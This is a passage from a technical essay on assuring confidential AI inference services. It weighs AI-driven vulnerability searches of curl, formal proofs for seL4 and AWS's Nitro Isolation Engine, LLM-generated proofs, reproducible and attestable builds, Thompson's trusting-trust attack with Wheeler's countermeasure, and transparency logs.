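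The August result is the most informative. Stenberg wrote on 24 August that Mythos could find nothing more and that Codex Security showed an empty list, according to *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026). An auditor who stopped when these two leading tools stopped would have declared the audit of curl finished. AISLE, the security company that Fort co-founded, then ran its own AI system and submitted 29 findings, of which AISLE (2026) reports that 28 were valid. Curl's maintainers fixed six of them as vulnerabilities in the next release and another 18 in the October release, which fixed 24 vulnerabilities in all.

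These are a vendor's accounts of its own success, but Stenberg supports the main point. In *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026), he credits the company with 35 published vulnerabilities over about a year, more than any other group or person has found in curl. Stenberg (2026) also announced that the October release fixed the first flaw since 2023 that the project rated high severity. Ten days after that release, his team had confirmed thirteen more vulnerabilities.

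Curl's June release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, including one from March 2001, according to SC Media's *Curl fixes 18 vulnerabilities, including a 25-year-old bug*. The maintainers fixed 9 more in September and 24 in October, for a total of 51 in three releases, compared with 188 in the previous 29 years.

The November search helps explain why claims about false alarms vary so much. In *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), Stenberg says that 41 of the 45 reports (91 per cent) identified a real problem, almost the same as the share that Anthropic's reviewers judged to be real in its larger scan. But the maintainers considered only 5 of the 45 (11 per cent) to be vulnerabilities. They had recently raised their threshold, so some of the others might have counted a year earlier. Stenberg writes in *ignore the slop* (2026) that invented reports, once a serious nuisance, had practically disappeared by spring.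 AI systems are still bad at telling a bug from a vulnerability, though he adds that people are too.

For P3, a flaw's relevance depends on this distinction. Somebody has to compare each report with the security policy, which takes hours to days per report according to Stenberg's slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). If a scan of the 593,000-line ARM monitor produced reports at the same rate per line as OSS-Scanner did for curl, there would be about 150 of them. At one working day each, they would take 1,200 hours to assess, compared with 3,950 hours for a person to read the code once. The AI search might cost only a few thousand dollars, but the whole audit would still cost about a third as much as a single human reading.

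### Incomplete audits, or affordable ones

This record may mean that earlier audits were less complete than people believed. FFmpeg, OpenBSD and curl were among the most carefully examined programs in the world, and each contained flaws that had gone unnoticed for 16 years or more. If a respected firm examined a trusted component in 2023 and reported no serious flaws, that report is now weaker evidence that the component is secure than it seemed at the time.

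Alternatively, complete audits of larger programs may now be affordable. A company can repeat a $20,000 search many times, and with different tools. Stenberg hopes to keep scanning curl until the tools "truly stop finding new problems". A sealed service may also be easier to audit than curl, which keeps changing. Curl's September release alone contained 302 bug fixes, and any fix can introduce a new flaw. If a small trusted component stays the same for years, each search adds to the results of earlier ones.

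Whether repeated searches can make an audit complete depends on whether some flaws are hard for every searcher to find. The table shows roughly how much this matters by giving the chance that no policy-breaking flaw remains. Like the estimate for P2, it assumes 0.5 bugs per 1,000 lines, one in ten of which breaks the policy. It also assumes that one search catches six flaws in seven, as DARPA's finalists did with planted flaws.

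| Lines | After one search | After three independent searches | After any number of searches, if one flaw in ten is invisible to all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 93% | 99.9% | 95% |
| 57,000 | 67% | 99% | 75% |
| 900,000 | 0.2% | 88% | 1% |

If searches are independent, three are nearly enough even for the tailored Linux kernel, and the old rule that trusted code should be small matters much less. If one flaw in ten is invisible to every search, no amount of searching will complete the kernel audit, but the small program still has a good chance of being free of relevant flaws. The evidence favours the second assumption. Two leading tools found nothing in curl shortly before a third found 28 problems, so a search can stop finding flaws while many remain. Stenberg also observes that AI tools find new examples of familiar kinds of mistake, but he has yet to see one report a new kind,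 so they could all miss a flaw of an unfamiliar kind.

AISLE's success also supports the more hopeful reading to some extent, because it shows that a different tool can find flaws that others miss. The useful measure is then the variety of searches rather than their number. But variety may be declining. Stenberg now receives duplicates because several people run the same tools, and Garrity counted 18 flaws in Anthropic's ledger that someone had fixed before Anthropic reported them. Rising overlap could mean that flaws are running out or only that the searchers have become more alike, and capture-recapture cannot distinguish between the two.

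The percentages in the table are also too high for software like curl. The 51 vulnerabilities in its three releases come to 0.29 per 1,000 lines, nearly six times the density that the table assumes. At that density, the 10,000-line program's chance of being clean after one search would drop from 93 to 66 per cent, although many of the 51 were minor and would not break a particular policy.

### Cheaper discovery and excess code

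Attackers can run the same searches. The security engineer Dino Dai Zovi argues that if AI makes flaws 10 to 100 times easier for attackers to find and exploit, any unnecessary exposed code becomes that much more of a liability. He concludes that defenders should prioritise reducing attack surfaces and trusted computing bases. Unmitigated Risk's *Smaller, Provable, and on Hardware You Own and Operate*, which quotes him, adds that organisations could once postpone this work because an attacker was unlikely to find any particular flaw soon.

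Suppose an attacker has a 0.1 per cent chance of finding any given flaw within a year. The chance of finding at least one is then 0.1 per cent for a program with one flaw and about 1 per cent for a program with ten. If each flaw becomes 100 times more likely to be found, those chances rise to 10 per cent and about 65 per cent. Removing the code that contains nine of the ten flaws then lowers the risk by 55 percentage points, compared with less than one before.

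*Smaller, Provable, and on Hardware You Own and Operate* recommends a trusted part that one person can characterise in a sitting. At 150 lines an hour, an eight-hour sitting covers 1,200 lines. VECODI's guard program is slightly longer than that, and every kernel in the table of line counts is far longer. By this standard, almost every design for a sealed AI workload has too large a trusted part.

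Dai Zovi's multiplier applies in full only if defenders do nothing. If defenders run the same tools first and fix the flaws they find, attackers have to find something those tools missed. For this reason, Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more in the long run, though they think attackers could have the advantage in the meantime. Much depends on how quickly maintainers fix flaws. By late May 2026, Anthropic had reported about 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to open-source maintainers, who had fixed 75. Many of those reports were recent, and a serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average. But some maintainers had already asked the company to slow down, and in July curl's maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month to rest.

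## What a machine-checked proof covers and what it leaves out

However many times an auditor searches a program for flaws, they still have to guess how many it contains. Formal verification instead provides a mathematical proof that the code meets a written specification. A program called a proof assistant checks every step of the proof, and the conclusion holds for every possible input. If P3 is true of any code, it should be true of code with such a proof.

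### A proof in miniature

Take a function that delivers messages between the users of one machine. It should copy a message into the recipient's mailbox only if the sender has permission, so it is a tiny reference monitor. The specification sets out what the function must achieve but not how. Let P be the set of permitted pairs of sender and recipient, and let box(r) be the message in recipient r's mailbox. When s sends message m to r:

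- If (s, r) is in P and m has at most 64 bytes, box(r) becomes m.
- Otherwise, nothing changes.

The implementation is ordinary C code. It keeps the permissions in a grid of bits and gives each mailbox 64 bytes of memory, one mailbox directly after another. It also records how many of those bytes are in use:

```
if (permitted[s][r]) {
    copy(mailbox[r], m, length);
    used[r] = length;
}
```

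A refinement proof connects the code to the specification. It uses a relation R(a, c), which is true when the computer's memory c represents the specification's state a. Here, a bit in the grid must be 1 exactly when the pair is in P, and the first used[r] bytes of each mailbox must be box(r). The proof then has to establish, for every a, c and c′:

if R(a, c) and the code turns c into c′, then the specification allows a step from a to some a′ with R(a′, c′)

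If the two states also match when the machine starts, they match after any number of calls.

The proof proceeds by cases, so nobody has to try individual inputs. If the sender lacks permission, the code changes nothing, as the specification requires. If the sender has permission and the message is short enough, the code writes only to r's mailbox. But if the message has 65 bytes or more, the code writes past the end of the mailbox and into the next one, where the specification allows no change. The proof fails in this case, which exposes the bug. Once the developer adds a length check, the proof succeeds for messages of every length.

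This establishes functional correctness, which means the code does what the specification requires. Security properties must be proved separately, as theorems about the specification. Integrity follows almost immediately here, because the specification never lets a sender without permission change a mailbox. Proving confidentiality involves comparing two runs of the system. If the runs differ only in data a user may not see, everything the user can observe must be the same in both.

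Code with a correct proof can still leak data. Suppose the machine gives a mailbox to a new user by setting used[r] to zero. The specification requires an empty mailbox, and under R the mailbox is empty. But the previous user's biopsy question is still in the 64 bytes, and a program that can read that memory directly can read the question. The proof doesn't rule this out because the specification describes the message in a mailbox, not the bytes that store it.

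### What it took to prove seL4

The main example of a proved kernel is seL4, the microkernel that could in principle replace Linux inside the seal. Its developers finished the proof of functional correctness in 2009. Heiser reports that the proof was 200,000 lines long for 8,500 lines of C and took 11 person-years, not counting work on reusable frameworks. Reading the same code once at 150 lines an hour would take 57 hours, so the proof took nearly 400 times as much work as a careful reading. The seL4 proofs have since grown to well over a million lines.

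In return, the proof rules out buffer overflows, crashes and every other departure from the specification in the code it covers. The proof goes well beyond class A1 of the Orange Book, which required proofs only about the design. The developers also proved that seL4 can enforce confidentiality, integrity and availability. For some processors, separate tools prove that the compiled binary has the same meaning as the C code, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

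Attempts at a proof also expose flaws, as with the oversized message. Developers recently proved the correctness of MCS, a version of seL4 for machines on which critical and less critical tasks share a processor. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026), work on the MCS proofs uncovered several flaws.

Each proof applies to a particular processor and set of options. The table combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with later results from its *seL4 News*.

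| Processor and board | Hypervisor mode | What the proofs establish |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm, i.MX 6 | off | Functional correctness, integrity, confidentiality, correct binary |
| 32-bit Arm, Tegra TK1 and Exynos 5 | on | Functional correctness |
| 64-bit Arm, Tegra X2 | on | Functional correctness, integrity, confidentiality |
| 64-bit RISC-V, HiFive | off | Functional correctness, integrity, confidentiality; only functional correctness for MCS |
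| 64-bit x86 | off | Functional correctness |

The confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm, new in 2026, had to account for virtual processors, whose contents sit in physical registers and can stay there when the kernel switches to another program. Barry (2026), who worked on the proof, says this required new techniques.

All these proofs assume that the kernel runs on a single processor core. None of them covers the startup code, the debugging interfaces or the hardware that controls which memory a device can reach.

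The biopsy service has Intel processors with many cores, so the relevant row is x86, the weakest of the 64-bit rows, which has no proof of integrity or confidentiality. The service would probably also have to keep Linux for its GPU driver and serving engine, and run it in a virtual machine on top of seL4. That requires hypervisor mode, which the proved x86 version disables. In July 2026, the seL4 developers fixed a flaw in this unproved mode that let a malicious virtual machine and its manager together run any code with full kernel privileges.

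### Flaws outside the proof

A proof also rests on assumptions. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists about 340 lines of assembly code for Arm processors and about 1,200 lines of startup code that are assumed to be correct. Reading all of this code would take about ten hours. The proofs also assume that the hardware works as its formal model predicts, that the kernel manages the processor's caches correctly, and that devices with direct access to memory do not misuse it. On the biopsy server, the processor's memory protection would have to prevent such misuse by the GPU.

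The confidentiality proof covers only the channels in the hardware model, which does not represent time. A program could therefore still detect another program's activity by timing its own memory accesses. Sison (2026) describes work on extending the seL4 proofs to such timing channels, but closing them also requires processor support. Earlier tests on x86 and two Arm platforms found no way to clear some of the traces that a program leaves inside a processor core, which made some timing channels impossible to close.

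The seL4 Foundation says its developers thoroughly review the unproved parts by hand. Even so, the July 2026 release fixed two flaws that affected proved configurations. One let a program with enough privileges crash the kernel on some 32-bit Arm processors by requesting a cache operation on memory that was no longer in use. This flaw was in every earlier version of seL4, and the developers rated it critical. The other, on Arm processors in hypervisor mode, let one program overwrite a value that another had left in a register. The proofs assume that cache maintenance and the saving of registers work correctly, so neither flaw contradicts them.

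For release 17.0.0, the developers then audited more of the code outside the proofs and fixed problems, a number of which Anthropic had reported. The seL4 Foundation says the audit strengthened the parts of the kernel that the proofs don't cover. In its announcement, the Foundation does not mention any flaw in the proved code, which is a much better record than curl's under similar scrutiny, but it also doesn't say how hard anyone searched that code.

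Fonseca and colleagues (2017) had found the same pattern in three verified distributed systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. A distributed system is a group of computers that work together, for example to keep matching copies of the same data. The team found 16 bugs through code review and testing. Some crashed servers and others returned wrong results, according to the paper's abstract, which Jones (2017) posted to a system safety mailing list in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*.

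In a reply, Faria (2017) quoted the passage reporting that the bugs were in the specifications, the auxiliary tools, and the "shim", the code that joins the proved part to the rest of the computer. The team found none in the proved protocols, although it searched for them specifically and spent more than eight months on the work.

Flaws in the specification, the shim or the tools can each undermine a proof. A specification can guarantee too little, as MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of lecture notes on the paper, points out. The notes mention the question of whether a request can take effect more than once. If a bank's specification allows this, a customer who resends a payment after losing the connection may pay twice, even though the code meets the specification. A faulty shim can pass a damaged message to the proved code. The tools can do the most harm, since a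 script that reported success whenever the verifier crashed would make any program appear proved.

Eight months without a bug in the proved protocols is good evidence for P3, and so is the record of seL4. But this covers only four systems, and the searchers could have missed something in each. A proof also narrows down where auditors need to look, because any remaining flaws must be in the specification, the assumptions or the tools, whereas after a search they could be anywhere in the program.

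### Proofs for cloud isolation

Researchers have begun to prove the security of hypervisors, the software that separates one cloud customer from another. Columbia Engineering (2021) announced SeKVM, a research hypervisor with a mathematical proof that it keeps virtual machines secure. Its developers say the proof covers machines with several processors, which the seL4 proofs do not.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) now has a formally verified component in commercial use, the Nitro Isolation Engine. It runs on servers with the company's Graviton5 processors and is the only part of the hypervisor that can access customers' data; the rest must go through its narrow interface. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* explains that the developers made a proof feasible by splitting off this component and writing it in a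 subset of Rust. Anderson's panel had proposed a similar separation in 1972.

According to *Nitro Isolation Engine*, the models and proofs came to about 260,000 lines when AWS announced the work to researchers in December 2025. The total had grown to about 330,000 by the time Chong, Dockins and colleagues presented the work at a 2026 conference. The team proved that the covered operations behave as specified, always finish and cause no runtime errors. It also proved that one virtual machine's operations cannot affect another's private state, and that an observer of the system learns nothing about that state except through disclosures the specification permits. A leak through a permitted disclosure does not violate the theorem, so those disclosures need a close reading.

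The proof covers the main operations for creating, running and removing a virtual machine. It does not yet cover the management of PCI devices or the virtual interrupt controller. Servers normally connect GPUs through PCI, so an AI service that uses GPUs would depend on the unproved part.

In *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, AWS vice president Saidi calls Nitro "the first formally verified cloud hypervisor". That description is too broad, because the proof covers only some operations of one component and assumes that the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct. Saidi says AWS plans to let third parties inspect the source code and the proofs. Anyone can already download the seL4 proofs and run them through the checker.

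A hypervisor with a machine-checked proof would do little for the person with the biopsy question, because that person's policy already treats the hypervisor as hostile. It would be more useful to an operator who wants to contain an AI model, but that operator would also need a proof about the filter on the model's one permitted channel.

Android's protected KVM (pKVM), a hypervisor for phones, has a certificate instead of a machine-checked proof. Google's *Android’s pKVM Becomes First Globally Certified Software* announced that pKVM had reached Level 5 of SESIP, a security evaluation scheme for connected devices. The levels run from self-assessment at Level 1 to Level 5, which SecurityWeek's *Google Says Android pKVM Earns Highest Level of Security Assurance* describes as resistance to highly skilled, motivated and well-funded attackers. According to DEKRA's *Strengthening Digital Trust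 for IoT Devices* (2025), DEKRA evaluated pKVM and a separate body, TrustCB, granted the certificate.

The certificate means that experts analysed pKVM, tried to break into it and were satisfied with the result. Like any search, theirs could have missed a flaw. But they examined a real product, whereas a proof covers only a model of one, so a tester might well have noticed the leftover bytes in the mailbox.

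Proofs about the monitors that manage confidential virtual machines can be much narrower. *ACE* (2025) presents a monitor for small RISC-V devices that removes the hypervisor from the TCB, and proves that a core part of the monitor's code is memory safe, meaning that it never reads or writes outside the bounds of its own data. Memory safety would have caught the oversized message, but it would not catch a monitor that checked the wrong row of the permission grid and delivered the biopsy question to a stranger, because every memory access would be within bounds. Sondhi, Zhang and colleagues argue that TEEs built as Rust hypervisors likewise need a separate proof of isolation, even if the language prevents memory errors.

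### Proofs written by language models

Most of the cost of a proof is skilled labour, so language models could change which programs are worth verifying. They are also better suited to writing proofs than to finding flaws, because a proof assistant rejects a bad proof automatically, while a person has to assess every vulnerability that an AI system reports. A failed proof attempt wastes only computing time. *PROMISE* (2026), which tests a proof-writing system on 223 theorems from the seL4 project, counts a success only if the proof assistant can replay the proof.

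Success rates vary widely. *Can Open-Weight LLMs Produce Kernel-Verified Coq Proofs?* (2026) gave six models one attempt each at 100 theorems in the proof assistant Coq. The best model proved 12, and three proved none. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) reports that AutoReal-Prover, a 7-billion-parameter model that can run on local machines, had a success rate of 51.67 per cent on theorems from seL4 and 53.88 per cent on those from other verification projects. An earlier system, Selene, reached 27.06 per cent on a different sample of 340 seL4 theorems.

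*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) uses a theorem about what happens when seL4 swaps two access rights to show where general models go wrong. Two reasoning models recognised that the theorem came from seL4 but misused *wp*, a tool that seL4's proofs rely on heavily. The tool works backwards from the desired result to the condition that must hold beforehand. In the mailbox example, the desired result is that the copy leaves all other mailboxes unchanged, and *wp* would give the condition that the message has at most 64 bytes. The researchers gave the models the proof assistant's error messages over several rounds, but the proofs still failed.

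A score of 52 per cent does not mean the model could do half the work of proving a new kernel, because people had already written the specification and divided the proof into theorems of a manageable size. The theorems the model failed to prove are probably the harder ones, and a complete proof needs all of them. The seL4 proofs have also been public since 2014, so a model's training data may include some of the answers. But AutoReal-Prover is a small model, and its score is weak evidence about the limit of what larger models can do.

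If models eventually write nearly all proofs, people will still have to decide whether the theorems are the right ones, and a proof assistant cannot help with that. As Heiser notes, nobody can prove that a specification has every property people expect of it, because those expectations are informal. Proving particular properties, such as confidentiality, leaves fewer of those expectations unchecked.

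Specifications can also be long. The Nitro proof relies on formal descriptions of the Graviton5 processor, the Rust code, the intended behaviour of each operation and the security properties. According to *Isabelle/HOL*, these take up much of the quarter of a million lines. If they made up a third of those lines, reading them once at 150 lines an hour would take about 550 hours, roughly ten times as long as reading the C code of seL4. Some of this work is reusable, because every program for the same processor can share one description of it.

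Letting a model write the specification as well would be risky, because a weak specification is easier to satisfy. For example, a function that discards every message meets the requirement that no message reach a recipient without permission. It is easy to notice what a one-sentence specification omits, but not what one of 80,000 lines omits. The specification therefore seems likely to become the bottleneck, although models still fail on many of the proofs too.

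### Why the inference stack remains unproved

None of these proofs covers a serving engine, a machine-learning library or a GPU driver. Size is one reason. The Linux kernel that Kurmus and colleagues tailored to a web server has 900,000 lines, about 106 times as many as the C code in the original seL4 proof. If effort grew in proportion to the code, proving that kernel alone would take about 1,200 person-years. Heiser reports that effort grows with the square of the specification's size. On that basis, if the specification grew in proportion to the code, the proof would take more than 120,000 person-years. The serving engine also changes often, and each change can break a proof. Outsiders cannot prove anything about GPU firmware without its code.

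Specifying what the stack should do is also hard. A natural rule for secrecy is that one customer's answer must not depend on what other customers ask. But an engine that processes questions in groups may add the same numbers in a different order when the group changes, and rounding can then change the result. A computer that keeps three significant digits gets 1,000 from (1,000 + 4) + 4, because it rounds 1,004 down each time, and 1,010 from 1,000 + (4 + 4). A bug-free engine could therefore break the rule. Its developers would have to fix the order of every sum, which could slow the engine down, or allow small differences and prove that they cannot reveal a secret. A policy that requires correct answers is even harder to specify, because nobody has a formal definition of a correct reply to a question about a biopsy.

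Proving the small monitors that confine the engine is more realistic. At seL4's rate of about 770 lines per person-year, Veil's 4,100 lines would take a little over five person-years, and Erebor's monitor, with under 5,000 lines, would take at most six and a half. Their specifications would cover who can read which memory, as seL4's does, and would not have to describe what a language model computes. A proof of Erebor's monitor would remove much of the doubt about the code that keeps a hostile engine from sending the biopsy question to the engine's author, but the engine could still leak information through the timing of its answers.

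## Showing that the code that runs is the code that was checked

Auditors read source code and most proofs are about it, but a server runs a binary. The person with the biopsy question sees neither. P4 is the claim that what runs is what people checked. For a remote user, it depends on a chain that starts with the auditors' copy of the source and ends with the phone sending or withholding the question.

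### The chain from source to phone

Let S be the source code that the auditors read, m* the measurement that the phone expects, and m the measurement in the server's attestation. Before sending anything, the phone needs to know that

m* = meas(build(S)) and m = m*

The hardware's signature covers only m. Somebody else has to establish that m* belongs to the audited source.

| Link | What establishes it | What an attacker can do without it |
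|---|---|---|
| The build used the source that the auditors read | A hash of that exact version | Build from a different copy |
| The binary came from that source | A repeated or witnessed build | Add code during the build |
| The expected measurement belongs to that binary | Anyone with the binary can compute it | Publish the measurement of a malicious binary |
| The server is running code with that measurement | Remote attestation | Run any code at all |
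| The phone compares the measurements before sending | The checking program on the phone | Receive the question whatever the attestation contains |

Attackers have already exploited gaps between source and binary. Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues (2025) describe two cases in *Attestable Builds*. In 2020, intruders took over SolarWinds' build server and added code to its network management software without changing the source code. Only a forensic examination of the build machines revealed the addition. In 2024, investigators found an attack on servers running the remote-login program OpenSSH. It relied on a malicious file that was in the release archive of XZ Utils, a compression package, but not in the project's repository. Hugenroth and colleagues add that audit reports usually identify a version in the repository, not the hash of the shipped binary, so a report alone would not have protected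 customers in either case.

The expected measurement can also come from a malicious binary. A speaker at FOSDEM (2024), a conference on open-source software, pointed out that any vendor in the TCB can supply such a measurement when outsiders cannot rebuild the software, and the attestation will still match. A service provider that compiles everything itself no longer has to trust the other vendors' binaries, but its customers still have to trust the provider.

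### What a valid attestation leaves open

Many AI agents reach language models through a router, a gateway that holds accounts with several model providers and forwards each request to one of them. The router decrypts everything that passes through it, so a malicious operator can copy passwords or change a command in the model's reply before the agent runs it. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents AEGIS, a router that forwards requests inside a TEE. Billing, logins and the choice of account stay on the operator's ordinary server, which never handles the text of a request.

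A small program on the user's computer checks the attestation before it sends a request. It requires four things:

- The signature traces back to the hardware's maker, and the TEE is not in debugging mode.
- The measurement equals m*.
- The statement contains a random number that the program has just chosen. Otherwise, the operator could replay an old statement.
- The statement contains a hash of the certificate for the current connection. Otherwise, the operator could pass on a genuine statement from one machine and receive the request on another.

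Even then, as Xie and colleagues point out, attestation proves the identity of the code, not that the code is benign. A relay that sent every prompt to its author would pass all four checks if its measurement were stored as m*. Users of AEGIS, or their coding agents, are therefore meant to audit the source first, rebuild it, and store the resulting measurement as m*.

The relay has 851 lines of code, which one person could read in under six hours at 150 lines an hour. Xie and colleagues planted ten flaws in a test version and asked two AI coding agents to audit it. OpenAI's Codex found eight and Anthropic's Claude Code found all ten, and neither reported a problem in the clean version. The test is small, so even an auditor that catches only 74 per cent of flaws would find all ten about one time in 20. The 851 lines exclude the enclave toolkit, the base image and the compiler, which Xie and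 colleagues expect the community to audit once for everybody.

The checking program, such as the one on the phone in the biopsy service, is part of the TCB. It has to run before the user sends anything. Xie and colleagues criticise existing gateways that let users verify only afterwards, when the operator already has the text. If the company behind the biopsy service also supplies the phone app that does the checking, an update could make the app accept any measurement, with no change on the server. The app therefore needs its own chain from audited source to the binary on the phone.

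### How many deployments outsiders can reproduce

A reproducible build lets anyone compile the audited source into an identical binary and so compute m* without relying on the developer. Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026), in *They don't care about this*, tested how many TEE deployments have reproducible builds. They started with 232 projects from a public list of SGX software and 35 products from the Microsoft and Google cloud marketplaces. They kept active projects that run in a TEE or supply code for one, and dropped marketplace products that customers could buy only by contacting the vendor. This left 115 deployments, 95 of them on SGX.

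To test a deployment, the team needed its source code and a reference, either a published measurement or a release binary from which to compute one. Both were available for only 27 deployments. Of the other 88, 59 had only source code, 7 had only a reference, and 22 had neither. The 88 make up 77 per cent of the sample, although the paper's abstract gives 80 per cent.

Wilde and colleagues compiled 25 of the 27. The other two needed software components that were no longer available. Seven builds matched their references using only public documentation, and three more matched after the developers supplied unpublished information. In total, the team reproduced 10 of the 115, so about 91 per cent were not reproducible.

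Some of the obstacles to reproducing official builds were trivial. For CCF, a Microsoft framework for confidential applications, the missing detail was the name of the folder where the official build had run. Gramine runs ordinary programs inside SGX. Its documentation listed Ubuntu 22.04 as the platform, but the developers had built the release on Debian 11 with particular library versions and compiler settings.

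Other obstacles were part of the design. The SGX version of Secret Network, a blockchain platform, contains a signature made with a secret key, so no outsider can produce the same file. SGX versions of the NGINX web server and the MongoDB database create a new certificate during each build, which changes the measurement. The team never learned the cause of 11 of the 17 failures because the developers did not reply.

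An outsider who finds a mismatch cannot tell whether anyone tampered with the software. The success rate also depends on which deployments are counted. The team could not reproduce any of the 31 academic projects in the sample. The success rate was 12 per cent among the other 84 deployments and 37 per cent among the 27 with both source code and a reference.

The study contains little evidence about servers like the one that handles the biopsy question. Only three deployments used Intel's TDX, and the team reproduced none of them. TDX reports five measurement values, and in the one case the team could test, two matched. The team reproduced four of the 15 deployments that used AMD's SEV-SNP, but the differences between technologies were not statistically significant. Build tools predicted success better than the technology did. Among the non-academic deployments, the team reproduced three of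 the seven that used Bazel, Nix or Yocto, which can fix the exact version of every input, but only three of the 57 with no identifiable build system.

Wilde and colleagues also interviewed 12 developers of SGX projects, half of them academics. Only one called reproducibility a priority, and eight gave it little or no priority. Seven took the word to mean that others could repeat their results, not that others could produce the same binary. Six complained of limited control over the build environment, which other teams or outside suppliers often manage. Others mentioned timestamps and folder names that end up in the binary, the complexity of SGX, and the difficulty of tracing a mismatch to its cause. One said companies know about the problem but do not want to spend staff time on it. The developer who prioritized reproducibility found that customers lose interest once they learn what verification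 involves.

The work can be fairly quick. At one developer's organisation, it took a full-time employee five to six weeks, about as long as reading 30,000 to 36,000 lines of code once. But another developer thought that confidential virtual machines contain too much software for anyone to guarantee reproducibility.

*Bitwise-Reproducible Kernel Builds for the WhatsApp TEE* (Lilly, 2026) gives some evidence against that view. Lilly, an engineer at Meta, compiled the Linux kernel repeatedly, hashed each of its roughly 4,800 compiled pieces, and compared the hashes from successive builds. Lilly traced each difference to a cause, such as a timestamp or a newly created signing key. After Lilly removed these causes, two builds were identical. Lilly writes that without reproducibility, attestation "degrades from a proof into a promise". Both matching builds came from Meta's development environment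 and used the standard kernel, not the modified one that WhatsApp runs. Lilly also turned off the signatures on loadable drivers, so a production system might need another way to control which drivers it loads.

### A malicious compiler

A reproducible build can still contain a backdoor. If everyone who rebuilds the software uses the same compromised compiler, they all get the same compromised binary, and the hashes match.

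*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) explains how to build such a backdoor without leaving a trace in any source code. Thompson's target was the Unix C compiler, which is itself written in C. He first changed the compiler's source so that it recognised Unix's login program and made it accept an extra password. He then added code that recognised the compiler's own source and inserted both changes into it. After compiling this version and installing the binary, an attacker can restore the original source, and the installed compiler will still insert the backdoor into every later version of itself.

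This attack could target the biopsy service's serving engine or the phone's attestation check. Reading the source code of either program, or of the compiler, would not reveal it. Thompson concluded that people cannot trust code they did not entirely create themselves.

Wheeler (2010), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, describes a test that detects the attack with the help of a second compiler. Let A be the suspect compiler's binary, s its published source and T the second compiler. Write c(s, X) for the result of compiling s with compiler X. The tester first confirms that c(s, A) = A, so the compiler can reproduce itself. The test then has two steps:

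B₁ = c(s, T)
B₂ = c(s, B₁)

If B₂ is identical to A, the source s accurately describes the binary A. B₁ normally contains different instructions from A, because a different compiler produced it. But if s is the true source of A, then A and B₁ behave the same way, so they must produce the same output when they compile s. A never runs during these two steps, so it cannot insert a backdoor into B₂, and if A contains one, A and B₂ will differ.

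The test requires a compiler that always gives the same output for the same input. It also assumes that T does not contain the same backdoor, which is more plausible if T has a different origin or is much older than A. T can be very slow, since it only has to compile one program. Wheeler demonstrated the test on the Tiny C Compiler, using GCC as T.

The method counters Thompson's attack, but somebody still has to audit the compiler's source, which for a compiler like GCC is far longer than seL4's. As Wheeler notes, a match shows only that nothing is hidden in the compiler's binary, so its source could still be harmful. The proofs about seL4's binary make that audit unnecessary on the processors they cover.

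### Attestable builds

Making a large project reproducible can take years. According to Hugenroth and colleagues, Debian, a version of Linux, needed 12 years to produce its first fully reproducible system image. They propose an attestable build, in which a TEE attests to a single build so nobody has to repeat it.

A public machine image starts inside the TEE and downloads the source code. A protected program records the hash of the source before the build begins. The build then runs in a sandbox, because its scripts can contain any code and might otherwise alter that record. At the end, the hardware signs a certificate that contains the measurement of the machine image and the hashes of the source and the finished binary. A recipient checks the certificate instead of compiling the source.

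The prototype took an extra 42 seconds to start, and builds took about 14 per cent longer, or up to 68 per cent with a stronger sandbox. It compiled the Linux kernel and the Clang compiler, and complex projects such as Clang needed no changes to their source code or build scripts. This approach would remove many of the obstacles Wilde and colleagues found, because a timestamp or new certificate in the binary would no longer matter.

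In return, the user has to trust the hardware's maker for both the build and the seal. If the build is reproducible, a fault in the processor could expose the biopsy question but could not make a false m* look correct, whereas with an attestable build it might do both. Hugenroth and colleagues point out that a build needs protection only against tampering, so many attacks that only leak data do no harm. They also suggest running the same reproducible build in TEEs from several makers. If the results agree, the user can rely on them as long as at least one maker's hardware is sound.

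An attestable build does not stop Thompson's attack, because a compromised compiler inside the TEE still produces a compromised binary. But the certificate identifies the machine image that contained the compiler, so people can later find and withdraw the affected binaries.

That image needs a trustworthy origin too. *Kettle* (2026) describes an attestable build system whose own releases are reproducible, so outsiders can rebuild it and then use its certificates for other software. *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026) explores having the developer supply a cryptographic proof that a particular compiler turned the source into the binary, which avoids the need for both trusted hardware and a repeated build.

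### What a transparency log adds

None of these methods stops a company from preparing a special version for one person. It could approve a second measurement and send it only to that person's phone. A transparency log, a public and append-only record of releases, makes this much harder to hide. The phone refuses any measurement that is not in the log. It also checks that the log has only grown since its last check, so the company cannot remove an entry afterwards. Both checks are quick. About 20 hashes are enough to prove that a log of a million entries contains a particular one.

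Google uses this approach for Project Oak, whose clients also require a signed endorsement of the binary from the developers. A log's operator could still show different people different versions of the log. Xie and colleagues note that no single client can rule this out, so outside witnesses have to compare the versions they see.

If the source code is closed, a log lets outsiders detect a change but not judge it. The entry is only a hash, so it shows that the company released a new version on Tuesday, but not whether that version corrects a spelling mistake or copies biopsy questions. To find out, someone has to inspect the binary, which is much harder to understand than source code. If the company keeps the binary secret as well, the entry is useful mainly as evidence. A court could order the company to produce the binary, and the hash would show whether it had produced the right one.

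An auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement could read private source code and publish its hash. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes an attestable build for such code, with a certificate that contains the hashes of the source and the build settings and the measurement of the resulting binary. The phone can then connect the audit to the running service without receiving the source or the binary. But the user has to trust this auditor, because nobody else can repeat the audit.

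### Every release reopens the audit

Any change to the measured code gives it a new measurement, so the phone needs a new m* and somebody has to check the new version. Suppose a service releases a version every T days and deploys it at once, and reviewers need R days to check it. The share of the time that users spend on reviewed code is then

1 − R/T if R is less than T, and zero otherwise.

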